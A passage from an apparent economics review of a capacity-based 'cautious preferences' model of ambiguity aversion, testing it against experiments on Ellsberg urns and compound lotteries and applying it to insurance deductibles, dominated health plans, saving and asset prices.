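Here r₁ and r₂ are the two estimates, w₁ and w₂ are the weights that respondents place on them, and R is the distance between the estimates. The constant, which varies with personal characteristics, represents what the respondent believed beforehand. If respondents only learned from the studies, c₁ and c₂ would be zero. Viscusi and Magat found significant aversion that increased with R at a decreasing rate.

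The predictions of cautious preferences again depend on how the states are described. The most natural description has two states, one in which the first study is right and one in which the second is. Moving to Area A is then a two-valued act, like a bet on a two-point deck. A cautious person understands it and answers with a weighted average of the two estimates, however far apart they are. Under this description, the aversion found in the survey contradicts the model.

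Suppose instead that she considers every risk between the two estimates equally likely. She then assumes the highest risk in each cell, so her answer exceeds the midpoint by R/(2N). With capacity 2, she would answer 187.5 for the narrow pair and 207.5 for the wide one, both well above the survey averages. Matching those averages requires a capacity of about 8 for the narrow pair and 11 for the wide pair. This difference in capacity may be noise, but it is in the same direction as the regression. The cautious premium is proportional to R, so it cannot increase at a decreasing rate unless the shape of people's beliefs changes as the studies move apart.

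The other models do not fit much better. A maxmin respondent who took both studies seriously would answer with the higher estimate. Only 3 of 65 respondents did so when the survey showed 150 and then 200. When it showed 110 and then 240, 13 of 58 did, but only 1 of 29 did when 240 came first. Many of the answers of 240 therefore probably come from attention to the last number shown rather than from fear of the worst case. In the smooth model, the premium for small spreads is roughly proportional to R², so it grows faster as R increases.

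A smaller part of the survey does suggest that people respond to the worst case. It described studies of terminal lymph cancer with an average estimate of 130 cases per million. The mean answer was 134.9 when the estimates ranged from 125 to 155, and 130.4 when they ranged from 105 to 135. Both ranges were 30 wide, so respondents reacted to how far the risk could rise above the average. Maxmin correctly predicts which range gets the higher answer, but it greatly overstates the answers. A cautious person who believes that either the highest or the lowest estimate is correct, with odds that give the stated average, would answer 130 both times.

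### When the odds over compositions are known

The subjects in the main deck experiment also valued bets with no ambiguity. Each unknown deck had a counterpart in which the experimenters stated the odds of each composition. In a second follow-up, with 98 subjects in the analysis, a ticket drawn at random from a bag set the number of red cards, with all allowed numbers equally likely. Each of these bets gives an even chance of winning under ordinary probability, as does a bet on the known deck.

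Most subjects did not value them equally. The table compares the shortfalls from the known deck in the main experiment.

| Red cards in the deck | Unknown composition | Stated odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 75 | 1.54 | 1.20 | 0.34 |
| 0 to 25, or 75 to 100 | 2.05 | 1.76 | 0.29 |
| 25 or 75 | 1.78 | 1.54 | 0.24 |
| 0 to 100 | 2.20 | 2.06 | 0.14 |
| 0 or 100 | 0.77 | 0.94 | −0.17 |

For the fully unknown deck, stating the odds removed only about 6 percent of the shortfall. Subjects who showed one effect tended to show the other. Of the 31 subjects who valued every bet with stated odds the same as the known deck, 30 were neutral towards ambiguity, compared with 10 of the other 157. The correlation between the two shortfalls across subjects was between 0.44 and 0.69 for each kind of deck.

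In the table, aversion to an interval deck, measured against the corresponding compound lottery (the bet with stated odds), is larger for the deck with 25 to 75 red cards than for the fully unknown deck. This contradicts one detail in Valenzuela-Stookey's account, which says that aversion measured this way falls as the deck's range narrows. Aversion does fall if one measures it against the known deck.

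The link between the two attitudes is harder to assess, because the model can treat a bet with stated odds in two ways. If the person combines the stated odds into a single chance of winning, the bet is a constant act, so the model predicts no shortfall. On this reading, the whole shortfall on unknown decks comes from a difficulty that vanishes when someone states the odds, but in the data most of the shortfall remains.

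The alternative is to treat the number on the ticket as the state. The bet with stated odds then has the same values as the bet on an unknown deck, and a cautious person whose beliefs match the stated odds values both equally. Capacity becomes a common cause of the two attitudes, because the number of compositions a person can keep track of determines how well she averages over them, whether or not she knows the odds. This fits the close association between the attitudes and supports the idea that much of what looks like ambiguity aversion is difficulty with two-stage bets. It still doesn't explain the failure on the deck with 25 or 75 red cards. That bet should be simple with or without stated odds, but subjects marked it down by about a fifth in both cases.

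Treating tickets as states also creates a problem for the theory. The model measures understanding by comparing acts with lotteries that the person can evaluate easily. An experimenter could run a lottery with a 50 percent chance by tossing a coin, or by drawing a ticket and then a card. The model can treat the coin toss as a constant act and the ticket as a state, but the axioms do not specify which random devices belong in which category. The axioms also rely on mixtures, which combine acts with stated odds. S-Independence and Double C-Independence assume that the person understands this kind of randomisation within each state, but the subjects who gave different values to two even chances apparently did not understand a similar kind.

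Recursive rank-dependent utility avoids the problem by dropping expected utility when the odds are known, but it has no counterpart to the capacity N. Valenzuela-Stookey suggests that future work could develop a model in which complexity limits choices between lotteries as well as between acts. Such a model would need another way to identify what a person understands, because it could no longer assume that a certainty equivalent stated as a lottery is easy to evaluate.

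## Whether people avoid ambiguity because it is hard to evaluate

Valenzuela-Stookey's model relies on the claims that people undervalue prospects they cannot fully understand, and that this is why they prefer to bet on the urn with known odds. The first claim could be true without the second. Someone might handle complicated prospects badly but avoid the other urn only because she doesn't know its odds. Several experimenters have tried to separate these two explanations by varying complexity and knowledge of the odds independently.

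### Lotteries with more outcomes

Sonsino, Benzion and Mador (2002), in *The Complexity Effects on Choice with Uncertainty*, reported that people chose an option less often the more complex it was relative to its alternative. Complexity also made choices noisier, so people picked the worse option more often. Moffatt, Sitzia and Zizzo (2015) measured complexity by the number of outcomes. They estimated that about half of their subjects disliked complexity, a third were neutral and the rest liked it, and that the dislike faded with experience. Bernheim and Sprenger's experiment with split prizes also suggests that people dislike complexity.

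These studies support Valenzuela-Stookey's premise only by analogy, because they used stated odds. If we treat the outcomes as values of an act, a cautious person who understands a prospect never values it more after one of its prizes is split into two with the same average utility. The model therefore fits the half of participants who disliked complexity, and the neutral third if their capacity was large enough. Reckless preferences would fit those who liked complexity.

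*Caution in the Face of Complexity* (de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues, 2025) also cites a study of option markets by Goodman and Puri. Many retail investors in the study preferred binary options, which pay either a fixed sum or nothing, to more complicated alternatives that strictly dominated them. Monotonicity rules this out, so these investors seem to dislike complexity more than the model allows.

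### Difficulty without aversion

Enke and Shubatt measured difficulty by how often people make mistakes, rather than by counting outcomes. They showed 1,148 people a selection from 2,220 lottery problems and paid a bonus for identifying the lottery with the highest average payout. This task has a correct answer whatever a person's taste for risk. The average error rate was 27 percent.

The number of outcomes had a modest effect. They estimate that going from two outcomes to seven in both lotteries raises the predicted error rate by about 4 percentage points, if nothing else changes. The dissimilarity of the lotteries mattered far more. Three of their examples of real choices show the difference. In each, the lottery paid about 7 dollars less on average than the sure payment.

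| Lottery | Sure payment | Share choosing the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| $18 (99%) or $33 (1%) | $25 | 9% |
| $8 (75%) or $52 (25%) | $26 | 42% |
| −$21 (25%), $0.50 (37.5%) or $1.50 (37.5%) | $2 | 4% |

The three-outcome lottery was the easiest to reject because the sure payment was higher than all three outcomes. The first two lotteries each have two outcomes, so a person with capacity 2 would understand both, but people made many more mistakes with the second.

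*The Complexity of Economic Decisions* (Gabaix and Graeber, 2024) proposes a measure of complexity that weights the components of a problem by their importance. Complexity rises with the number of important components and falls when one of them dominates. Cautious preferences have a similar feature, although capacity itself is a count. Suppose an act pays 0, ½ or 1 and a person has capacity 2. If the three values are equally likely, her ambiguity premium is 0.167. If the middle value has a probability of 2 percent and the others 49 percent each, the premium is 0.01. The act has one value more than she can handle in both cases, but the extra value adds very little to the premium when it is unlikely.

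Enke and Shubatt also studied how difficulty affects choices between a lottery and a sure payment, using 6,501 problems. Complexity pulled choices towards fifty-fifty. Compared with simple lotteries of the same expected value, people chose complex ones less often when the lottery was worth more than the sure payment, and more often when it was worth less. Caution about complexity would have made them choose complex lotteries less often in both cases. Lotteries with more outcomes were no less popular than others, and people were, if anything, more likely to choose them when they were bad bets. Most experiments offer lotteries worth at least as much as the sure payment, so noise alone could make their subjects look averse to complexity.

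So far, undervaluation of options that are hard to evaluate appears clearly only in prices. In an earlier experiment by Enke and Thomas Graeber, people gave certainty equivalents for lotteries and reported how unsure they were of their answers, which economists call cognitive uncertainty. When de Clippel and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that certainty equivalents fell by about 27 percent as reported uncertainty went from none to complete. This held even where a pull towards some middle value should have had no effect. Under cautious preferences, a single ranking determines both prices and choices, so undervaluation should appear in both.

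### Seven possible compositions or two

Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016), in *Ellsberg Paradox*, directly compared the effects of complexity and unknown odds. They asked 717 undergraduates to rank four bags of white and black chips. Subjects named a colour and won 50 or 100 dollars, depending on their group, if a chip drawn from the bag matched it, and 5 dollars otherwise. One in ten played for real money.

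In one version of the experiment, the known bag held 5 white and 3 black chips. The ambiguous bag held two chips of the colour the subject chose and six of unknown colours, so it had seven possible compositions. In the other version, the known bag held 3 white chips and 1 black, and the ambiguous bag held one chip of the chosen colour and one of unknown colour, so it had only two possible compositions. Each version also had two compound bags, whose compositions depended on coin flips or a die roll with known odds. If the ambiguous bag's possible compositions are equally likely, all the bags in a version offer the same chance of winning, 5/8 in the first and 3/4 in the second.

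Suppose a cautious person has capacity 2, and that winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. When the ambiguous bag has seven possible compositions, she values it at about 0.46, compared with 0.625 for the known bag. When it has only two, she understands it and values it at 0.75, the same as the known bag in that version. If she thinks one colour is more likely for the unknown chip, she can choose that colour and do better than 0.75. So in the two-composition version, no cautious person, whatever her capacity, should strictly prefer the known bag.

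| Preference | Seven compositions, $50 | Seven compositions, $100 | Two compositions, $50 | Two compositions, $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known bag over ambiguous bag | 80.7% | 81.4% | 79.7% | 88.6% |
| Known bag over simpler compound bag | 70.4% | 71.4% | 59.5% | 66.1% |
| Simpler compound bag over more complex one | 61.6% | 64.8% | 46.9% | 46.6% |
| More complex compound bag over ambiguous bag | 60.8% | 54.7% | 71.6% | 74.5% |

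People did not avoid the ambiguous bag any less when the number of possible compositions was cut from seven to two. The percentages count a tie as half a choice for each bag, so they overstate the share of people with a strict preference. But even if nobody strictly preferred the ambiguous bag with two compositions, at least 59 percent of the 50-dollar group and 77 percent of the 100-dollar group strictly preferred the known one.

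The results for compound bags are mixed. A cautious person with capacity 2 who treats each composition as a state should prefer the simpler compound bag in both versions, because it has two possible compositions and the other has three or four. Subjects preferred it only when the more complex bag also involved a second coin flip. They showed no clear preference when the more complex bag differed only in using a die roll to choose among three compositions. This suggests that people object to extra stages more than to extra possible compositions. Kovářík and colleagues use the same idea to explain why people mind the deck with 0 or 100 red cards so little.

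In the theory Kovářík and colleagues propose, a person subtracts a fixed amount from every prize in a complex bet. The deduction matters less when prizes are larger, so raising the prize should make complex bets more attractive. The prize made no significant difference in the version with seven compositions. In the version with two, the higher prize made people more likely to prefer the known bag to the ambiguous one (p = 0.019). Kovářík and colleagues suggest that people also think harder when more is at stake, which works against the effect of the deduction. With this addition, the theory allows a shift in either direction, so the prize results give it little support. Cautious preferences predict no shift, because changing the prizes rescales the value of every bag equally.

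About three quarters of subjects in the second version ranked a compound bag with three compositions above an ambiguous bag with two. Kovářík and colleagues infer that people may find unknown probabilities more complex than additional branches. But if unknown probabilities count as complexity, then complexity is no longer a separate explanation for ambiguity aversion.

### Actuaries and students

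If limited understanding causes ambiguity aversion, people trained to work with probabilities should show less of it. Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* (2023), tested this with 84 risk professionals at an international congress of actuaries in Berlin and 125 students at Bocconi University in Italy. The professionals averaged 13 years of relevant experience, and 90 percent had at least a master's degree. Subjects bet on the colour of a card drawn from each of several decks, and they chose the colour themselves. A winning bet was worth 20 euros to students and 200 euros to actuaries, though only one in ten actuaries was paid.

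Aydogan and colleagues calculated how far each deck's certainty equivalent fell below that of a deck known to be half red, as a share of the larger of the two certainty equivalents. The table compares the averages with the prediction for a cautious person of capacity 5 who treats compositions as states, thinks them equally likely and has utility linear in money.

| Deck | Cautious, capacity 5 | Actuaries | Students |
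|---|---|---|---|
| All red or all black, even odds stated | 0 | −0.007 | 0.010 |
| 25 or 75 percent red, even odds stated | 0 | 0.023 | 0.136 |
| All red or all black, odds unknown | 0 | 0.121 | 0.130 |
| 25 or 75 percent red, odds unknown | 0 | 0.106 | 0.181 |
| Any composition | 0.19 | 0.190 | 0.191 |

A capacity of 5 matches the last row for both groups, but no capacity can explain the results for the decks with two possible compositions and unknown odds. Actuaries discounted even the deck that is either all red or all black by 12 percent, nearly two thirds of their discount for the fully unknown deck.

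Students marked down the deck with 25 or 75 percent red cards by 14 percent even when they knew the odds. Actuaries marked it down by an average of 2 percent, which was not significantly different from zero after a correction for multiple tests. So the actuaries handled a two-stage bet better, as their training would suggest, but they were just as averse to the fully unknown deck as the students were.

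Aydogan and colleagues then used regressions to test what predicts Ellsberg aversion, a person's aversion to the fully unknown deck. They measured aversion to complexity by how much less a person valued the 25-or-75 deck than the all-or-nothing deck when she knew the odds, and aversion to unknown odds by how much less she valued the all-or-nothing deck when she did not know them. Each extra percentage point of aversion to unknown odds went with an extra 0.74 points of Ellsberg aversion for actuaries and 0.43 for students. For aversion to complexity, the figure was 0.25 for students and −0.17 for actuaries, which was not significant.

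Multiplying these estimates by the average attitudes gives a rough idea of how much each attitude matters. Among students, complexity accounts for about 3 points of the 19-point premium on the fully unknown deck, and unknown odds for about 5. Among actuaries, unknown odds account for about 9 points and complexity for none. Much of the premium remains unexplained in both groups.

Of the 35 actuaries who were not neutral towards ambiguity, 15 valued both bets with stated two-stage odds exactly as they valued the known deck, as did 19 of the 96 non-neutral students. In both groups, nearly everyone who valued the two-stage bets incorrectly was also non-neutral towards ambiguity. Trouble with compound odds therefore seems to go along with a reaction to ambiguity, but some people react to ambiguity without having that trouble.

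The comparison is limited because the actuaries were about 20 years older than the students, played for ten times the stakes with only a one-in-ten chance of payment, and training was not randomly assigned. A defender of the capacity model could also argue that the actuaries' skill with stated odds does not carry over to unknown compositions. But that argument would undermine the idea that capacity is a general limit on how many values a person can handle.

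### Explaining the bet

Training takes years, but an experimenter can also try to improve participants' understanding during the experiment. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, used the urns from their experiment on dominated plans. Each student bet once, on white from the known urn or on green or yellow from the unknown one, and won 10 dollars if the colour matched. An expected utility maximiser would never bet on white, which wins with probability 0.49.

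Some students could also choose Raiffa's hedge, a bet in which a coin toss after the draw set their colour to green or yellow. Before choosing, some students watched short videos. One explained that this bet wins with probability one half whichever ball comes out. The other pointed out that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed. For students without the coin option, the videos described an imaginary coin.

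A cautious person treats the coin bet as a constant act worth 0.5, so she should never bet on white when the coin bet is available. When it isn't, a person who thinks all compositions are equally likely bets on white if her capacity is 33 or less. If her capacity is higher, she values a bet on green at more than 0.49.

| Videos watched | Bet on white, no coin option | Bet on white, coin option |
|---|---|---|
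| None | 45% | 37% |
| Case for the coin | 27% | 29% |
| Case against the coin | not run | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% |

The students clearly did not fully understand the problem after the standard instructions, because the videos changed their choices without adding any information about the payoffs. With the coin option, the overall pattern of choices differed between students who saw both videos and those who saw none (p = 0.007). The fall in bets on white alone was less certain (p = 0.057).

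Without the coin option, bets on white rose from 45 to 58 percent after both videos, so clarification did not eliminate ambiguity aversion. The rise could be chance (p = 0.142), and the video arguing for the coin lowered the share to 27 percent when students saw it alone. The strongest result is that, after both videos, 58 percent bet on white without the coin option and 23 percent did with it (p < 0.001), but Kuzmics and colleagues added this test after seeing the data. They conclude that, with better understanding, more people behave as models of ambiguity aversion predict, avoiding the unknown urn when they cannot hedge and hedging when they can.

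This pattern is as consistent with a cautious person with limited capacity as with a maxmin one. However, the 23 percent who still bet on white with the coin available fit neither. If people avoid the unknown urn because they find it hard to evaluate, a better understanding should have made them avoid it less. One possible reply is that the videos taught hedging but not valuation, so a student who learned about the coin was no better at averaging over the urn's 101 possible compositions. Also, 17 percent of students without the coin option said the videos had made their preferences less clear, compared with 3 percent of those with it.

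Teaching people to average would be a better test. De Clippel and colleagues describe two studies that did something close to this. In 2024, Wu and co-authors found that teaching people to reduce a compound lottery to a single chance of winning eliminated their aversion to compound lotteries but not to ambiguity. In 2015, Yoram Halevy used other methods and found that such teaching seemed to reduce ambiguity aversion for about half of the subjects. So difficulty with averaging may explain some people's Ellsberg choices, but the results differ on how many.

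### When difficulty creates ambiguity

Valenzuela-Stookey explains ambiguity aversion as a response to complexity. De Clippel and colleagues reverse this explanation. They propose that a difficult problem produces "internal ambiguity", meaning that a person is unsure of her own answer and reacts as she would to an urn with unknown contents. They ran three experiments with 2,245 people in total and focused on the roughly 70 percent who passed a comprehension quiz on the first attempt. All bets paid 30 dollars or nothing.

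In a task on updating beliefs, subjects received information from which they could work out that the chance of a ball being purple was 50 percent. They priced a bet on purple and another bet in which the numbers of purple and green balls were swapped, which was equivalent to betting on green. They valued these bets at $12.70 on average, compared with $14.30 for a simple 50–50 lottery. As with Ellsberg's urn, no single probability, right or wrong, can justify undervaluing both bets. Fifty-four percent of subjects gave the two bets a lower average value than the simple lottery, and 19 percent gave them a higher one. Even among subjects who correctly reported a 50 percent chance for both bets, 40 percent undervalued them.

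Subjects saw two circles of dots flash on a screen and bet on which had more. Guessing at random wins half the time, so the bet can't be worth less than a 50–50 lottery. In the hardest versions, people who were relatively unsure of their answer still valued the bet at about a dollar less than the lottery.

Subjects valued a two-stage lottery at $2.56 less than a simple one with the same 50 percent chance of winning. When it was easy to see that the two-stage lottery's chance was 50 percent, the gap was only 19 cents.

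The number of outcomes explains none of these results, because every bet has two possible payoffs and C0 requires an exact price for each one. One could extend the model by treating the possible answers to the problem as states. For example, a person with capacity 2 who thinks that the right chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent would value the bets on purple and green at 0.35 each. But this extension would have to explain why she is uncertain about the answer.

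To check whether difficulty was responsible, de Clippel and colleagues gave another group the updating problem in a form that needed the same arithmetic but made the steps obvious. Average cognitive uncertainty fell from 35 to 15 percent. According to their 2026 slides of the same title, the undervaluation shrank to 33 cents on average, and the median subject showed none. Most of the difficulty therefore came from working out what to calculate. In the compound-lottery experiment, combining the two stages into one reduced the undervaluation from about $2.50 to $1.40, so having two stages accounts for about 44 percent of it.

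Subjects also priced a bet on an ordinary Ellsberg urn. Among those who were relatively unsure of their answer to the updating problem, each extra dollar of Ellsberg aversion was associated with undervaluing the updating bets by another 38 cents, compared with 11 cents among more confident subjects. This pattern resembles the weighted rule for simple bounds, under which the premium is large only when a person is both pessimistic and short of capacity.

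The same data give less support to the idea that limited understanding produces Ellsberg's choices. Cognitive uncertainty and Ellsberg aversion were uncorrelated in all three experiments. If cognitive uncertainty reflects a low N, people who were less sure of their answers should have avoided the unknown urn more. The measure is imperfect because subjects reported how unsure they were about updating, dots or compound lotteries, not about the urn. An experimenter could ask subjects how unsure they are about the value of the Ellsberg bet, and test whether the premium falls when the urn has fewer possible compositions.

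## Insurance, saving and wage contracts

Insurance policies and shares suit the model better than bets on urns do, because their payoffs can take many values however one describes the states. Valenzuela-Stookey applies cautious preferences to both, and to wage contracts. In the insurance and saving applications, payoffs only fall as the state gets worse, so the simple bounds are step functions that one can work out by hand.

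### What a lower deductible is worth

A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. Suppose that losses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that a risk-neutral buyer has a policy with deductible d. She pays the whole loss if it is below d, and d otherwise.

A cautious buyer values the policy at its simple lower bound, which means that she rounds her costs up. With capacity N she can use N − 1 cut-offs, and on each interval between them she assumes the cost at the upper end. Her best cut-offs are evenly spaced at d/N, 2d/N and so on up to (N − 1)d/N. Her estimated cost is then

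d − d²(N − 1)/(2N),

compared with a true expected cost of d − d²/2. Differentiating with respect to d gives her gain from a marginal cut in the deductible:

1 − d(N − 1)/N, against 1 − d for a fully rational buyer.

With a deductible of d = 0.4 and capacity N = 2, the buyer's only cut-off is at 0.2. She treats every loss above 0.2 as if it cost her the full 0.4, so she expects to benefit from a lower deductible with probability 0.8, when the true probability is 0.6. Her estimate falls to 0.73 with capacity 3 and 0.64 with capacity 10. With capacity 2, she would pay 0.17 for a large cut in the deductible, from 0.4 to 0.2, while a rational buyer would pay 0.14.

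Valenzuela-Stookey proves that, for any continuous distribution of losses and a policy that gives full cover above the deductible, a person with a lower capacity will pay more to reduce the deductible by a given amount. He connects this with the preference for low deductibles that David Cutler and Richard Zeckhauser documented in 2004.

The result depends on losses that vary a lot, but many insured losses are rare. Suppose a household has a 5 percent chance of a loss each year, and every possible loss is above 1,000 dollars. With a 1,000-dollar deductible, it pays either nothing or 1,000 dollars. A cautious buyer of any capacity understands this policy, so she would pay 25 dollars to halve the deductible, as a rational buyer would. Even if some losses are smaller, she never puts the cost of the 1,000-dollar deductible above 50 dollars, so she would pay no more than that to halve it. Caution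 therefore explains little of any strong preference for low deductibles on rare losses.

The direction of the bias also depends on whether she already has a policy. Under Truman Bewley's inertia assumption, she compares the new policy's lower bound with the old one's upper bound. If she has capacity 2 and a policy with a 0.4 deductible, the most favourable view she can take of it is that she pays 0.4 when the loss exceeds 0.4 and nothing otherwise, or 0.24 on average. Her least favourable view of a 0.2 deductible is that it costs her 0.19 on average. She would therefore pay only 0.05 to switch, compared with the rational 0.14. If she had no policy yet and were choosing between the two, she would pay 0.17 more for the lower deductible.

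### Coverage rates and caps

Many policies cover only a fraction c, the coverage rate, of the loss above the deductible. Valenzuela-Stookey shows that a cautious buyer over-reacts to small changes in both the deductible and the coverage rate if the policy has no cap on what she pays. The over-reaction to the coverage rate can be much larger. Suppose the policy with a deductible of 0.4 stops giving full cover and leaves her a small share of the loss above the deductible. The largest loss would then cost her slightly more, and she applies that extra cost to every loss above her cut-off of 0.2. She values coverage at 0.48 per unit of the coverage rate, while a rational buyer values it at 0.18.

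An out-of-pocket cap limits the policyholder's total payment, apart from the premium. If a policy has a deductible of 0.4, a coverage rate of 80 percent and a cap of 0.5, she reaches the cap when the loss is 0.9. With capacity 2, her best cut-off is at 0.25. She assumes that she will pay 0.25 if the loss is below the cut-off and the full cap if it is above. Small changes in the deductible or the coverage rate do not affect this estimate, so she places no value on them. She values each unit of reduction in the cap at 0.75, although she would reach the cap only a tenth of the time.

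Valenzuela-Stookey's article gives two conflicting accounts of caps, and neither holds in general. In one passage, a binding cap makes the buyer ignore the coverage rate when that rate is high enough. In a later one, when there is a cap and the rate is high, she responds to the rate more than a rational buyer does. In the example, a buyer with capacity 2 ignores the coverage rate until it reaches 83 percent. Above that, the cap no longer binds and she over-reacts. With capacity 3, she puts one cut-off above the deductible even at 80 percent, and she values extra coverage at about 0.05 per unit, less than half the rational 0.125.

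His result on the cap itself is clearer. A cautious buyer would pay less to lower the cap as her capacity rises. He suggests this may help explain why people like full insurance, which costs them the same in every state and is therefore easy to understand.

The model fits Jason Abaluck and Jonathan Gruber's 2011 study of prescription drug plans for older Americans less well. They found that people gave too little weight to expected out-of-pocket costs relative to premiums. A cautious buyer gets the premium right but overestimates her out-of-pocket costs, so she usually gives those costs too much weight. She resembles the people in the study only when a cap leads her to ignore the deductible and the coverage rate.

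### When maxmin becomes one pessimistic belief

Under all of these policies, a larger loss never leaves the buyer better off. If a maxmin buyer's set of priors contains a belief under which large losses are at least as likely as under any other belief in the set, that belief gives the lowest expected utility for each of these policies. She therefore chooses exactly as an expected utility maximiser with that belief would.

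A maxmin buyer can be indistinguishable from a cautious one by her choice of deductible alone. Suppose the maxmin buyer's worst belief is that the loss is 1 with probability 1/N and uniform otherwise. Her expected cost with full cover above a deductible d is then d/N + (1 − 1/N)(d − d²/2), which equals the cautious estimate for every d.

The other features of a policy distinguish the two. The table gives the value of a small improvement, per unit of change, when N = 2. The capped policy is the one described above.

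| Improvement | Rational | Cautious | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower deductible, full cover above 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Higher coverage rate, almost full cover above 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Lower deductible, capped policy | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Higher coverage rate, capped policy | 0.125 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Lower cap, capped policy | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The maxmin buyer is pessimistic about every feature in the same way, because her belief does not change with the policy. The cautious buyer's cut-off changes with the policy, so she may care a great deal about the deductible in one policy and not at all in another. A bet that the loss will be below ½ would also distinguish them, because the cautious buyer would value it using a probability of ½ and the maxmin buyer ¼.

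### Plans that are never cheaper

A health plan is dominated if another plan with the same care costs less in some circumstances and never costs more. In 2017, Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied the plan choices of 23,894 employees at a large American firm. The firm's plans differed only in premiums and cost sharing. At the firm's prices, nearly every plan with a low deductible was dominated by an otherwise identical plan with a high one. Most employees chose a dominated plan, at an extra cost equal to 24 percent of their premiums.

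Other firms also offer dominated plans. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, studied employers that offered both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. At roughly half of them, the high-deductible plan was financially better across a wide range of health needs, with expected savings typically above 500 dollars a year.

A person with cautious preferences can be indifferent between a dominated plan and the plan that dominates it. Suppose her medical costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10,000 dollars, and both plans cover half of the costs above the deductible. One plan has a 1,000-dollar deductible. The other has no deductible but a premium that is 500 dollars higher. If her costs are 1,000 dollars or more, she pays the same total under either plan. If they are lower, the plan with the deductible is cheaper.

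With capacity 2, her best cut-off is at 5,000 dollars for both plans. She assumes she will pay 3,000 dollars if her costs are below that and 5,500 dollars if they are above it, so she values the two plans equally. The plans differ only when her costs are small, and she has used her only cut-off elsewhere. The dominated plan costs her 25 dollars more on average. In this example she remains indifferent up to capacity 7. With capacity 8, she puts a cut-off below 1,000 dollars and prefers the plan with the deductible.

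In general, she is indifferent if her lowest cut-off for the high-deductible plan is at or above its deductible and the premium gap equals the most that the lower deductible could save her, which is the coverage rate times the difference in deductibles. Valenzuela-Stookey's lemma uses one minus the coverage rate instead. This seems to be a mistake, because it would make the gap zero for a plan with full cover. This indifference cannot arise with full cover above the deductible, because all her cut-offs are then below the deductible.

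He predicts that people who expect larger losses are more prone to the mistake, because their cut-offs move up towards the large losses. He predicts the same of people with lower capacity. Bhargava and his co-authors did find more dominated choices among employees with higher expected costs. Valenzuela-Stookey's article wrongly describes dominated choices as positively correlated with earnings, although it predicts that low earners will make more of them. The original study found that low-income employees were significantly more likely to choose dominated plans, which supports the article's prediction if earnings rise with capacity.

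But indifference is a weak explanation of what these employees did. At the firm, a lower deductible often raised the premium by more than it could save. By Monotonicity, a cautious person never strictly prefers a dominated plan. If the premium gap in the example rose by one dollar, she would choose the plan with the deductible, whatever her capacity. Valenzuela-Stookey acknowledges this and suggests that people may also have trouble working out what a plan pays in each state, a difficulty his model rules out.

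In follow-up experiments, Bhargava and his co-authors concluded that people chose dominated plans mainly because they did not understand health insurance, and that the size and complexity of the menu mattered much less. Valenzuela-Stookey still sees room for a measure based on partitions, because the number of features needed to describe a plan did not predict dominated choices. But nobody has tested whether the number of distinct payoffs predicts them. Inertia does not support the model either, because most of the employees stayed in inefficient plans the following year, whereas a person with Simple Bounds preferences would switch to a plan that dominates her own.

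### Saving more while holding less of the risky asset

In the saving application, a person divides her wealth among spending now, a safe asset and a risky one, then spends the proceeds in a second period. A cautious person rounds the risky returns down. According to Valenzuela-Stookey, she puts a smaller share of her savings into the risky asset than a fully rational person would, but she saves more in total.

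Someone who expects a low return on saving may still save more, because the low return has two opposing effects. She expects each dollar she saves to bring back less, which discourages saving. But she also expects to be poorer in the second period, so each dollar she gets then is worth more to her. The second effect is stronger if her relative risk aversion, γ, is above 1. When her wealth rises by 1 percent, the value to her of an extra dollar falls by about γ percent.

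Suppose γ is 2, she gives equal weight to both periods, the safe asset returns what she put in, and the risky asset returns 0.7, 1.2 or 1.6 times the investment with equal probability. With capacity 2, she treats a return of 1.6 as if it were 1.2.

| | Share of savings in the risky asset | Share of wealth saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 66% | 49.3% |
| Cautious, capacity 2 | 28% | 49.9% |

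Caution more than halves the risky share but hardly changes total saving.

Valenzuela-Stookey states both results for every γ of at least 1, but his proof of the portfolio result relies on a condition that holds only when γ is at most 1. The proof of the saving result needs γ to be at least 1. As written, the two proofs overlap only at γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), where the two effects on saving cancel and a cautious person saves the same amount as a rational one.

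The argument can be repaired for higher values of γ. The portfolio proof needs only that a marginal move into the risky asset is more attractive to the investor when the return is higher. This is true if the best possible risky return is at most γ/(γ − 1) times the safe return. The limit is 2 for γ = 2, so the example above satisfies it, but it is only 1.25 for γ = 5. Above this limit, the result may still hold, but the proof does not establish it.

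Field evidence on saving and insurance gives the prediction little support. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) uses records from a large public university and a survey of its employees, and finds that people in dominated health plans were also more likely to forgo their employer's matching retirement contributions. If both mistakes come from low capacity, the model gets the direction of the effect on saving wrong. However, a matching contribution is nearly free money, so forgoing it looks more like a failure of Monotonicity or of attention than like caution. These people may also have saved in other ways.

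The model also has only two periods. The 2020 paper explains why a longer horizon would be difficult. As information arrives, the simple bounds a person uses to value a plan may change, so she might abandon a plan she chose earlier. A model with more periods would have to specify whether she foresees this.

### The price of the risky asset

To study prices, Valenzuela-Stookey assumes that everyone is alike and has the same certain income in both periods. Prices must therefore adjust until nobody wants to buy or sell either asset. The safe return then depends only on people's patience, not on their capacity. He shows that the price of the risky asset rises with capacity if people are cautious.

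Let r be the payoff of one unit of the risky asset, and ignore discounting. Risk aversion hardly matters for a very small purchase, so the investor will buy if the price is below L(r), the value of the payoff's simple lower bound. L(r) rises with capacity, so the price at which she stops buying rises too.

If she instead sells the asset short, she receives the price now and owes r later. Rounding her position down means rounding up what she owes, so she will sell only if the price is above U(r), the value of the simple upper bound. At any price from L(r) to U(r), she neither buys nor sells, and the market clears. Suppose the payoff is uniformly distributed between 0.70 and 1.50 dollars, so its expected value is 1.10 dollars.

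| Capacity | Lowest market-clearing price | Highest market-clearing price | Expected return at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 22% and −15% |
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.18 | 8% and −7% |
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 4% and −4% |

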